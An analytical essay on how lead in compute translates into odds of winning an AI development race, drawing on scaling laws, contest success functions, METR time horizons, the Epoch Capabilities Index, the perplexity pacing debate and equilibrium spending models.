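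Gundlach and colleagues used minus loss to argue that a lead in compute eventually stops mattering. They compare a developer whose budget stays at $1,000 with one that starts at the same point and increases its spending 3.57-fold a year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. If t is the number of years, the gap in loss is

A(3.92^t × C0)^(-α) - A(14.0^t × C0)^(-α)

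where C0 is about 10^20 FLOP. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap first widens and then closes. Setting its derivative to zero puts the peak at

t = ln(ln 14.0 / ln 3.92) / (α ln 3.57)

which is 3.3 years with α = 0.155, and nine or ten years with the 2020 exponent. The table converts the gap into a chance of winning, using the σ of 0.030 from the earlier example.

| Years | Big spender's compute relative to its rival's | Gap in loss | Big spender's chance, skill = minus loss | Tokens a judge needs |
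|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 70 times | 0.202 | 99.9% | 13 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.088 | 95% | 30 |
| 20 | 110 billion times | 0.012 | 60% | 220 |

The last column, from a different part of Gundlach and colleagues' argument, shows how much text an ideal judge would have to read, on average, to tell with 95% confidence which model predicts it better. This amount is 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. They take its growth as further evidence of convergence, because the models become harder to tell apart.

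I think this also has the opposite implication for a race. The judge always finds the better model eventually, so a gap of 0.012 is enough to decide a sufficiently long contest, whether it is long because the systems handle billions of tokens or because customers keep comparing them. The 60% in the table assumes that luck stays the same size while the gap shrinks, which suits a contest of fixed length but not one that the two sides can prolong.

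Gundlach and colleagues assume that both developers are learning to predict a fixed body of human text. They accept that the gap could keep growing in adversarial settings, where a contestant gains by finding situations its rival doesn't know, and where small differences in performance can have large effects on who wins, as in a running race. They are also unsure how far the argument extends to models trained by reinforcement learning or on data they generate themselves.

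Fogelson and colleagues, a team that includes all three authors of the earlier paper, replied to this problem by asking which performance measures converge. A measure P converges, in their definition, if

P(b^t × C0) - P(a^t × C0)

goes to zero over time for every starting budget C0 and every pair of growth rates b > a > 1. They prove two theorems about measures that are smooth and never fall as compute rises:

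- **Bounded measures:** if P has an upper limit, it converges, because both developers' scores climb towards the same least upper bound.
- **Unbounded measures:** if P has no upper limit, it converges if and only if P(C)/ln(ln C) goes to zero. This theorem also requires the slope of P against ln(ln C) to be eventually monotone, which rules out curves that keep speeding up and slowing down.

The growth rates from the example show why ln(ln C) is the boundary. On a scale of ln C, the gap is t × (ln 14.0 - ln 3.92), which grows by 1.27 every year. On a scale of ln(ln C), the gap depends on the ratio of the two logarithms and settles at ln(ln 14.0/ln 3.92), or 0.66. Any unbounded measure that grows more slowly than ln(ln C), such as ln(ln(ln C)), lets the poorer developer catch up.

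If P is skill and the noise is constant, the theorems imply that the odds approach even on any measure that converges. The big spender's chance of winning levels off at 66% on the ln(ln C) scale with σ = 1, and approaches 100% with logarithmic returns. The condition for a lasting advantage is much weaker than the one in Tullock's formula, because skill can grow far more slowly than ln C and still leave the leader ahead.

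Fogelson and colleagues don't apply the theorems to races. They say that positional rewards, such as a government contract that goes to the best model, fall outside the framework because they depend on several developers' capabilities at once. Even on a bounded measure, the developer with more compute is always slightly ahead, and without any luck it would win every time, as in an all-pay auction. They suggest win rates or Elo for cases with some randomness, but this again requires a contest success function and an estimate of how large the luck is compared with the gap between developers.

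### The dispute over perplexity

The choice of scale became a policy question in late 2026. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is the exponential of loss, so OpenAI's "log-perplexity" is the same as loss. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor their models. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, called for agreed limits on how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

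OpenAI measured its models on unpublished code from its own codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70.

The table measures the size of these steps on three scales. Nobody knows the floor for this data, so the floors of 0 and 0.6 are only examples.

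| Step | Minus loss | Minus log loss (floor of 0) | Minus log reducible loss (floor of 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (0.99 to 0.91) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4 to the mathematics model (0.91 to 0.76) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| The mathematics model to 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.58 |

On the plain loss scale, the next step is slightly smaller than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Assuming a loss floor of 0.6, it is two and a half times as large. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki concedes the floor is unknown. A limit at a particular loss would still be definite, but how much capability lies between two limits depends on how loss is converted to capability.

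The trend over time bends sharply. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A saturating curve in compute can produce this bend if effective compute suddenly grows much faster, so the bend isn't evidence against saturation. It may also be partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord suspects this, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

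Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives the figures behind this objection. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below o3.

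This is a more serious problem than the choice between minus loss and its logarithm, because every scale on which lower loss means higher skill puts GPT-4.5 above o3, while the index puts it below. A modeller who used pretraining loss alone would have to count the gains from reinforcement learning as luck, which would make compute look less decisive than it is.

Pretraining still explains much of a reasoning model's capability. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov predicted the capability scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models (models whose weights anyone can download) from the loss of the underlying pretrained model and the release date. Together, these explained 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year, about half as fast (95% range 35% to 75%) as the best open-weight models improved overall. Ivanov isn't sure the result would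 hold for closed models, or if a limit on loss pushed developers to put their effort elsewhere.

Ivanov's fit is linear in loss, which I think is only weak evidence for using minus loss as the skill scale. A straight line and a logarithm are nearly the same over a modest range, and the fit doesn't compare the two.

Some people doubt that any of these scales can be right. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares loss to human reaction time, which tracks intelligence without being proportional to it. It also objects that equal steps in the log-odds of outscoring someone needn't be equal steps in ability. That objection seems correct, but estimating the odds of winning a race requires only a scale on which equal steps mean equal changes in the log-odds of winning, and records of who beat whom can supply one.

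### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

Loss does not measure the gains from using compute for reinforcement learning during training or for inference, which is running the finished model. A model that reasons longer before answering uses more inference compute. The public evidence on both uses is mostly benchmark scores plotted against the logarithm of compute.

In 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, and published two charts of its scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. One chart plots the score against inference compute and the other against reinforcement-learning compute. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but each chart spans about a hundredfold increase. Over that range, the score rose from roughly 20% to 80% with more inference compute, and from roughly 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning. A later chart for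 o3 shows a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

Treating each problem as an opponent of fixed strength, as with CoinRun, converts these results into exponents. A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised the odds of a correct answer from 1:4 to 4:1, a 16-fold improvement, so the exponent is ln 16/ln 100, or 0.60.

| Compute | Increase | AIME score | Exponent r |
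|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, o1 | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 0.60 |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 0.30 |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 to o3 | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 0.33 |

These values are similar to those from games other than Hex, but they're rough. I read them off charts of a single test, and mixing easy and hard problems flattens the curve, which lowers r. Most of the scores also lie in the middle of their range, where almost any S-shaped curve looks straight.

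Using the exponents for reinforcement learning can mislead even more, because they describe returns to only one part of the compute budget. Suppose a developer uses 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Raising that tenfold adds only 9% to its total compute, yet with r = 0.30 it doubles the odds of a correct answer. Measured against total compute, decisiveness is about 8. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning still doubles the odds but multiplies the total by 5.5, so decisiveness drops to about 0.4.

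So a new training method can make compute look extraordinarily productive while the method still uses little of it. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 suggested that by July 2025 the company was already using roughly equal amounts of compute for the two stages. An exponent estimated from the early reasoning models would badly overstate the value of a lead in total compute after that point.

Inference compute can produce Hirshleifer's difference form. Suppose a system solves a problem 1% of the time and a reliable checker picks out any correct answer. After n independent attempts, the chance of failure is 0.99^n, so every extra 100 attempts cut it by 63%, however many came before. The logarithm of the inverse error rate is therefore linear in compute. In the contest where the first system to fail alone loses, the odds of winning depend only on the gap in attempts once both systems are reliable.

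Benchmarks don't show this pattern, because their problems vary in difficulty. Fogelson and colleagues report that the share of problems solved after n attempts often fits exp(-cn^(-d)), where c and d are positive constants. The same formula relates accuracy to training compute, and it makes the error rate fall as a power of n. Easy problems are solved in a few attempts and hard ones take many, and the sum of many exponential curves looks like a power law. A developer working on one well-defined problem with a checker, such as a proof, may therefore face something close to the difference form, while one selling answers to any customer faces something closer to the ratio form, even if both use the same model.

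## Records of released systems

Rival developers use different algorithms and data, so a modeller also needs to know how skill has varied with compute across systems that different teams have released. Researchers have compiled records of this for chess programs, Go programs and language models.

### Chess and Go programs

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) matched the Elo ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, and of Go programs since 1990, with the speed of the machines that ran them, measured in positions examined per second for chess and floating-point operations per second for Go. This is compute used during play, like the search in Jones's Hex experiment, rather than training compute.

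| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 31 | 104 |
| Elo points per tenfold compute (standard error) | 242 (16) | 246 (24) |
| Exponent r | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Share of variation in Elo explained | 88% | 49% |
| Typical distance of a program from the line | 180 points | 396 points |
| Elo points per tenfold compute, first differences | 93 (55) | 209 (37) |

The exponents are close to those from most of the controlled game experiments. The Deep Blue team used a similar figure, 200 rating points per tenfold increase in speed, when planning the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov.

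The last row checks for spurious correlation. Any two quantities that rise for decades will correlate, so Thompson and colleagues also compared the change in rating from one observation to the next with the change in computing power. The Go slope held up fairly well, but the chess slope fell to 93 points, and changes in computing power explained only 3% of the variation in chess rating changes. This test may understate the effect of computing power, since programmers may need years to exploit a faster machine. The chess version also uses 82 observations where the main fit uses 31, so the two slopes come from somewhat different data.

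Better algorithms explain part of the rise in chess ratings. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 PC would have played at Kasparov's level, whereas Deep Blue needed a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second. The 88% in the table can't be compute's share of the rise, because it comes from a regression on compute alone and so includes the effect of any improvement in algorithms that happened at the same time.

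The scatter around the line measures differences between teams that a controlled experiment removes. If each program's distance from the line is an independent draw from a normal distribution, a chess program with ten times its rival's computing power has the higher rating 83% of the time, and a Go program 67% of the time. With only twice the computing power, the figures are 61% and 55%. This luck stays with a program from match to match, so playing more matches doesn't average it out. Programs from the same year may differ less than programs from different decades, so the figures are only a rough guide to a race between programs built at the same time.

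Thompson and colleagues also fitted Elo as a power of computing power and got an exponent of 0.05 in both games. On that curve, a tenfold increase in computing power adds about 140 points for the slowest chess machines and about 320 for the fastest. The two fits are hard to compare because one regression predicts Elo and the other predicts its logarithm, which depends on the scale's arbitrary zero. The chess data span eight orders of magnitude of computing power but don't rule out a mild power law.

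### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Language models have no tournament record as long as that of chess. Chatbot leaderboards rate them from users' votes, but most of the evidence consists of benchmark scores, and a benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into one scale by assuming that

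expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(-a × (capability - difficulty)))

Each model has one capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope a. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the benchmark as the opponent, except that the slope varies between benchmarks. The fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. To fix the units, WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, is set to a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index, rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

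The fit uses no information about compute, yet capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Ho and colleagues measured the rate of increase within three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in a family share an algorithm and data. On average, capability rose by 0.168 for each unit of ln C. WinoGrande has a slope of 1, so r is 0.168 on WinoGrande. On a benchmark with twice the slope, r is twice as high. The index therefore gives evidence about the shape of returns but doesn't determine a single value of r.

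Even the evidence about shape depends on the formula. If we doubled the distances between all models and benchmarks above some level of capability, and halved the slopes of those benchmarks, the predicted scores would change only where a benchmark tests models on both sides of that level. If few benchmarks do, a curve that bends at that level would fit almost as well as a straight one. Ho and colleagues also replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which predicted scores about equally well. Equal steps on the index may therefore not be equal steps in log-odds.

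A single index score also does not show specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. A developer with a lower index score than its rivals could therefore win a prize for coding.

### Task horizons and compute

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a more natural unit, the time a human expert takes to complete a task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by METR, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the expert time for tasks that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR runs each model on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of expert time.

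Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied how time horizon grows with training compute in two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A power law fitted well over about four orders of magnitude, with horizon growing as compute to the power of 0.454, so doubling compute lengthens the horizon by 37%. A single exponent for both families explained 91% of the variation within them, and 95% after an adjustment for the Llama models, which were all trained on the same amount of text regardless of size. Many of the horizons were estimated from benchmark scores rather than measured directly.

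The points level off slightly at the top. To allow for this, Whitfill and colleagues fitted the logarithm of the horizon to (C^ρ - 1)/ρ, which is the Box-Cox family from earlier with ρ in place of β. The estimate of ρ was negative, which means that returns saturate, and the fit improved to 97%. They treat this as weak evidence because the data cover only two families of models.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. With an exponent of 0.454, effective compute would have to grow 11-fold a year to produce the earlier rate and 160-fold a year to produce the current one. The post predicts that horizon growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending, which the earlier reinforcement learning calculation also suggests.

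METR is also running out of hard tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set in January, but the latest models fail relatively few of its tasks, and since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. A bend in the trend for frontier models could therefore be an artifact of the test.

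### Task length as an opponent's strength

To get a contest success function from the horizon, a modeller has to know what a longer horizon does to the odds. Jacob Hilton, first author of the CoinRun and Dota 2 study, offers an answer in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. A longer task is more likely to contain an unusually hard step, and Hilton assumes that the hardest step decides the outcome. The task draws random numbers in proportion to its length t, the model draws a number of its own that depends on its ability, and the model succeeds if it holds the highest. This is the random-draws contest again, with a task as one of the players. If H is the model's horizon,

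chance of success = H / (H + t)

The odds of success equal the ratio of a model's horizon to the task length, so each doubling of task length should lower the log-odds by ln 2, or 0.69, for every model.

Hilton checked this prediction by running METR's own code on 14 models. The table gives some of the fitted slopes.

| Model | Change in log-odds per doubling of task length | Relative to the predicted -0.69 |
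|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | -0.49 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3 | -0.65 | 0.94 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | -0.78 | 1.13 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | -0.56 | 0.81 |
| o1 | -0.51 | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | -0.70 | 1.01 |
| Average of all 14 models | -0.60 | 0.86 |
| Humans | -0.39 | 0.56 |

Only two of the 14 models have slopes as steep as predicted. Hilton expected somewhat shallower slopes, because task lengths are noisy measures of difficulty and noise flattens a fitted curve. The slopes show no clear trend, even though the fitted horizon rises from about two seconds for GPT-2 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is reasonable support for treating the logarithm of the horizon as a measure of skill.

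*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI varies with the time it takes a human, allowing the relationship to take any smooth shape. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it is close to linear in log time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A modeller who treats them as equal gains in skill will overstate progress between 3 and 30 minutes.

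Errors in the human times matter less if they affect every task equally. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change time horizons by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor adds the same constant to every system's skill, so the odds don't change. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which would distort the scale.

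### From horizons to the ratio form

Suppose that the horizon grows as a power of compute, H = cC^γ, and that skill is the logarithm of the horizon. Then

s(C) = ln H = ln c + γ ln C

Returns are logarithmic. If two systems compete directly in Hilton's model, each drawing its numbers and the highest winning, the first system's chance is

H1 / (H1 + H2) = C1^γ / (C1^γ + C2^γ)

which is Tullock's formula with r = γ. Whitfill and colleagues' exponent gives r = 0.454, or a 58% chance of winning with twice the compute. If we use the average slope in Hilton's table instead of the predicted one, r falls to 0.39, close to the CoinRun values.

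The same r applies to the customer from the previous section, who drops whichever system is first to fail a job that the other completes. In Hilton's model, a system's odds of completing a job of length t are H/t. The first system's odds of keeping the customer are therefore (H1/t)/(H2/t), which equals H1/H2 because t cancels. This ratio form holds exactly for jobs of any length, whereas the loss-based model approached it only when both systems were reliable.

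That calculation assumes that the two systems fail independently, which is doubtful. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the apparent luck therefore belongs to the task, and both systems face the same task. If the task's numbers stay fixed while each system draws its own, the odds become

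H1(H1 + t) to H2(H2 + t)

A system with twice its rival's horizon is then a 2 to 1 favourite on very long tasks and nearly a 4 to 1 favourite on very short ones. Shared difficulty removes some of the luck that would otherwise help the weaker system, and can raise r up to twice γ.

### The constant-hazard model

Hilton was responding to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had proposed that a long task is a chain of short steps of equal difficulty. A model has the same small chance of failing at each step, and one failure ruins the task. The chance of success then halves with each additional horizon's worth of work:

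chance of success = 2^(-t/H)

The next table compares the two models, with task lengths given as multiples of the weaker system's horizon. The last two columns show how often a system with twice that horizon keeps the customer, assuming independent failures.

| Task length | Weaker system's success, Bradley–Terry | Weaker system's success, constant hazard | Stronger system keeps customer, Bradley–Terry | Stronger system keeps customer, constant hazard |
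|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 80% | 84% | 67% | 68% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 67% | 71% |
| 4 | 20% | 6% | 67% | 83% |
| 8 | 11% | 0.4% | 67% | 94% |

The models give nearly the same results for short tasks. For long tasks, a lead in horizon is far more valuable under constant hazard, because the weaker system almost never finishes.

The constant-hazard model can also produce saturating returns. In the earlier race to be first to solve one problem, each system's strength is its chance of success per attempt, which is 2^(-t/H) under this model. Substituting H = cC^γ gives exp(-(t ln 2/c) × C^(-γ)), the strength function of a saturating power law. The same record of horizons can therefore support either shape of returns, depending on why models fail at long tasks and what a system must do to win.

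Ord's constant-hazard model needs only one fitted number for each AI model, while METR's logistic curve needs two. But Ord's model predicts that the log-odds of success fall by at least 0.69 per doubling of task length, and by 0.96 around the horizon. Most of Hilton's slopes are shallower than either figure. Noise in the task lengths would flatten the curve under both models, but Ord's needs more noise to match the data.

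Hilton pointed out that the constant-hazard model leaves out an AI's ability to recover from small errors, while the Bradley–Terry version leaves out failures on steps other than the hardest. Ord replied that constant hazard is a first approximation for other models to improve on, and suggested modelling a task as a sequence of steps of varying difficulty.

Fogelson and colleagues use the constant-hazard argument to explain why horizons might follow a power law. If each step fails with a small probability ε, the horizon is proportional to 1/ε, so if ε falls as a power of compute, the horizon grows as a power of compute. However, if ε fell only as fast as reducible loss, the exponent would be 0.155, about a third of Whitfill and colleagues' estimate. Either compute reduces errors on whole steps faster than errors on single tokens, or something else, such as recovering from mistakes, also lengthens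 the horizon.

### Separating compute from everything else

Since 2023, AI developers have increased compute, improved their algorithms and collected better data all at once. Ho and colleagues' estimates show how much the method of separating these matters:

- **All models together:** capability rises by 0.22 for each unit of ln C.
- **Within the Llama families:** it rises by 0.168 on average, with a range from 0.12 to 0.20.
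- **All models, allowing for release date:** it rises by about 0.12, judging from the reported gains per year.

The first figure is too high because it counts gains from better algorithms as gains from compute. Controlling for release date should correct this, but newer models usually also have more compute, so the regression can hardly separate the two effects. The Llama figure avoids this problem, but it is based on 12 models from one company. A modeller could reasonably pick any of the three figures, and the highest gives almost twice the log-odds advantage of the lowest for the same lead.

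Factors other than training compute can matter a lot, as GPT-5 and Grok 4 show. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and Ho and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 used about a fifth as much training compute as Grok 4. On the Llama slope, Grok 4 should have been ahead by 0.27 units of capability, but it was behind by 0.14. The difference of 0.41 equals about nine months of progress at the frontier.

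The compute figures are uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that compute data are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. Whitfill and colleagues built their history of OpenAI's compute from tax filings and other spending estimates, then guessed which chips the company had used, at what price and how intensively. Random errors in the compute figures flatten the estimated slope, while algorithmic progress steepens it, so the estimate could be too low or too high.

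Reasoning models made the records even harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that the index and the logarithm of METR's horizon both rose two to three times as fast for reasoning models as for others. Developers had started using more inference compute and more reinforcement learning within the same few months. A regression on training compute would show a steeper slope after these changes even if the returns to training compute had stayed the same. An index built from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, didn't accelerate.

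Records of released systems also leave out the failures. A developer that abandons a disappointing training run publishes no score for it, so the spread of scores among released systems understates the role of luck in building one.

Compute is also used to run the experiments that improve algorithms, so for some purposes a modeller shouldn't separate the two. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, this indirect effect depends on whether a developer also hires more researchers. With the values they quote for OpenAI, the long-run exponent is about 0.60 for a lasting lead in compute alone and about 0.89 for an equal lead in both compute and researchers. Both figures assume that the leader keeps its discoveries to itself. If rivals copy them immediately, only the direct effect of 0.454 remains.

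### What tenfold effective compute buys

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute would improve a system by about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability within a profession, and would also allow three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast. The post puts "huge error bars" on the 1.2.

GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, and scored 0.5 standard deviations higher on the SAT, 1.2 higher on the LSAT and 1.9 higher on AP calculus. o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved on the previous model by about one standard deviation in programming contests and on AIME. Redwood Research believes each step used about ten times the effective compute in reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero's training curve suggests a gain of two to four standard deviations, but a single run can make progress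 look faster than it is.

If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of human standard deviations, returns are logarithmic on that scale. Redwood Research also considers a rank scale, on which a tenfold increase improves a system's position among professionals 20-fold, for example from 1,000th best to 50th. The two scales can be compared by treating a system that matches the best of N people as if it had drawn N random numbers in the contest described earlier. On the rank scale, N rises 20-fold for each tenfold increase in effective compute, so r is log10(20), or 1.3, at every level. If the extra copies and speed also add independent attempts, r rises to about 1.9.

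On the standard-deviation scale, r rises with ability, because people become rarer at an increasing rate towards the top of a normal distribution. Counting only the gain in quality, r is about 1.2 for a system two standard deviations above the median professional and 2.7 for one five standard deviations above. The two scales therefore agree for systems at the level of a good professional, but give very different odds in a race between systems better than any human.

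Redwood Research prefers standard deviations to rank overall, though it thinks rank may work better around the level of the best humans. Its main argument against rank is that it implies too slow a rate of progress beyond that level. It expects that the best Go program developers could now build would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, though that program might have only 3 to 8 orders of magnitude more effective compute than the first program to beat the human champion.

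## How equilibrium spending changes with the shape of returns

The earlier sections took each developer's compute as given. In a race, developers choose how much to buy, and each one's best choice depends on how much its rival buys. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither developer could do better by changing its own choice alone. The equilibrium is pure if each developer picks a single amount, and mixed if at least one picks at random among several amounts.

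Suppose two developers choose at the same time, the winner gets a prize worth V, and a unit of compute costs one unit of money. The loser doesn't get its spending back. The first developer's expected profit is then

V × p - C1

where p is its chance of winning, f(C1) / (f(C1) + f(C2)).

### Equal prizes

A developer should keep buying compute until the next unit costs as much as it adds to the expected prize. An extra unit raises the log-odds of winning by r(C1)/C1, where r(C1) is local decisiveness. A small rise in the log-odds raises p by p(1 - p) times as much. The extra unit is therefore worth V p(1 - p) r(C1)/C1, and setting this equal to its cost of 1 gives

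C1 = V p(1 - p) r(C1)

If both developers value the prize equally and spend the same amount, p is one half and p(1 - p) is one quarter. The condition becomes

C = V r(C)/4

Each developer spends r(C)/4 of the prize. The condition rules out gains from small changes in spending, but we also have to check large ones, such as dropping out. Each developer wins half the time, so its expected winnings are half the prize. If r(C) is above 2, each developer spends more than that and would do better to drop out.

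With logarithmic returns, r(C) is constant and each developer spends rV/4. This spending is 15% of the prize at the Starpilot exponent of 0.60, and 32% at Jones's fitted slope for Hex. Baye and colleagues confirm that this is an equilibrium for any r up to 2. Many economists assume that r is at most 1, and Jia and colleagues attribute this to the technical convenience of having a pure equilibrium. That assumption would fit most of the game experiments, but not a race in which luck averages out over many encounters and r rises to 4 or 5.

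With linear returns, r(C) = kC and the condition becomes C = VkC/4. The only solution is zero unless V equals 4/k. When the two developers are level, an extra unit of compute is worth kV/4 however much they already have. If V is below 4/k, the extra unit is never worth its price, and neither developer spends anything. Hirshleifer calls this outcome peace and counts it as an advantage of the difference form, because the ratio form can't produce it. Under the ratio form, if both sides spend nothing, either one can raise its chance from 50% to 100% with a single dollar. Zero can stand for whatever compute the developers would have bought without a race, because adding the same amount to both sides leaves the odds unchanged in the difference form.

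If V is above 4/k, each developer gains by buying another unit of compute whenever their budgets are equal, so each wants to outspend the other. No pair of budgets can satisfy both, so there is no pure-strategy equilibrium.

For the two power laws, write κ for b/σ on the rising curve and for A/σ on the saturating one. Substituting the formulas for r(C) gives

- **Rising power law:** C = (κβV/4)^(1/(1-β))
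- **Saturating power law:** C = (καV/4)^(1/(1+α))

Spending grows faster than the prize under the first exponent, which is greater than 1, and more slowly than the prize under the second, which is less than 1. If the prize quadruples, each developer spends 16 times as much when β = 0.5, but only about 2.5 times as much when α = 0.5.

The next table applies the condition to the four curves calibrated earlier, on which a developer with 100 units has a two-in-three chance of beating one with 50.

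| Prize V | Logarithmic | Linear | Rising power law | Saturating power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 0 | 8.8 | 35 |
| 400 | 100 | No pure equilibrium | 140 | 89 |
| 600 | 150 | No pure equilibrium | No pure equilibrium | 116 |

All four curves give the same odds between 50 and 100 units, yet at a prize of 100, each developer's spending ranges from nothing to 35% of the prize, depending on the curve. The ranking of the curves by spending also changes with the prize. At 100, spending is highest under the saturating curve, but at 400 it is higher under the rising curve than under the saturating or logarithmic one.

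At a prize of 600, the formula for the rising curve gives spending of 315 units each, more than half the prize, so each developer would lose 15 on average. The pure equilibrium fails at a slightly smaller prize, about 539, where each developer spends 254 and expects a profit of only 15. A developer that cut its spending to 6 units would still win 4% of the time and make the same profit.

With the saturating curve, by contrast, local decisiveness is highest at small scale. The formula has each developer spending more than half of any prize below 35, so a pure equilibrium exists only for larger prizes.

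### When no pure equilibrium exists

With the linear curve and a prize of 400, a developer whose rival has no compute does best to buy 85 units. The rival would then buy about 85 more, or 169, and the first developer would respond by buying 254. Because the rival does better to give up and buy nothing when it faces more than about 196 units, it would drop out. The first developer could then cut back to 85, and the cycle would start again.

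An equilibrium still exists if developers can randomise their spending. *Success in contests* (Levine and Mattozzi, 2021) proves this for a very broad class of two-player contests, including every contest success function considered here. For the difference form with equal prizes, *Equilibrium in the symmetric Hirshleifer contest* (Ewerhart and Sun, 2018) shows that there is exactly one equilibrium, which uses a finite number of spending levels, including zero.

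In this example there are two levels, zero and some amount x. A developer that moves from zero to x gains the same chance of winning whether its rival is at zero or at x, because the difference form is symmetric. For the developer to be indifferent, the gain must be worth exactly what it costs:

400 × (chance of winning with x against 0 - 1/2) = x

The solution is x = 161, which wins 90% of the time against a rival that spends nothing. Spending 161 units is better than spending slightly more or less only if the rival spends 161 units 57% of the time and nothing 43% of the time. Each side then spends 92 units on average, close to the 89 for the saturating curve and the 100 for the logarithmic curve. The lack of a pure equilibrium therefore makes spending unpredictable, but not necessarily high.

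*A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) offers one defence of the assumption that a company sets its budget by chance, which may seem odd. If each side repeatedly chooses the best reply to the record of its rival's past choices, the frequencies of both sides' choices converge to the mixed equilibrium. This defence is more useful for rivals who compete repeatedly than for a race that happens once.

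Che and Gale (2000) had already solved a related model in *Difference-form contests and the robustness of all-pay auctions*. In their model, a contestant's chance of winning rises in a straight line with its lead until victory is certain, which amounts to replacing logistic noise with uniform noise. In the mixed equilibria, a contestant's positive spending levels are evenly spaced, at intervals of twice the lead that guarantees victory.

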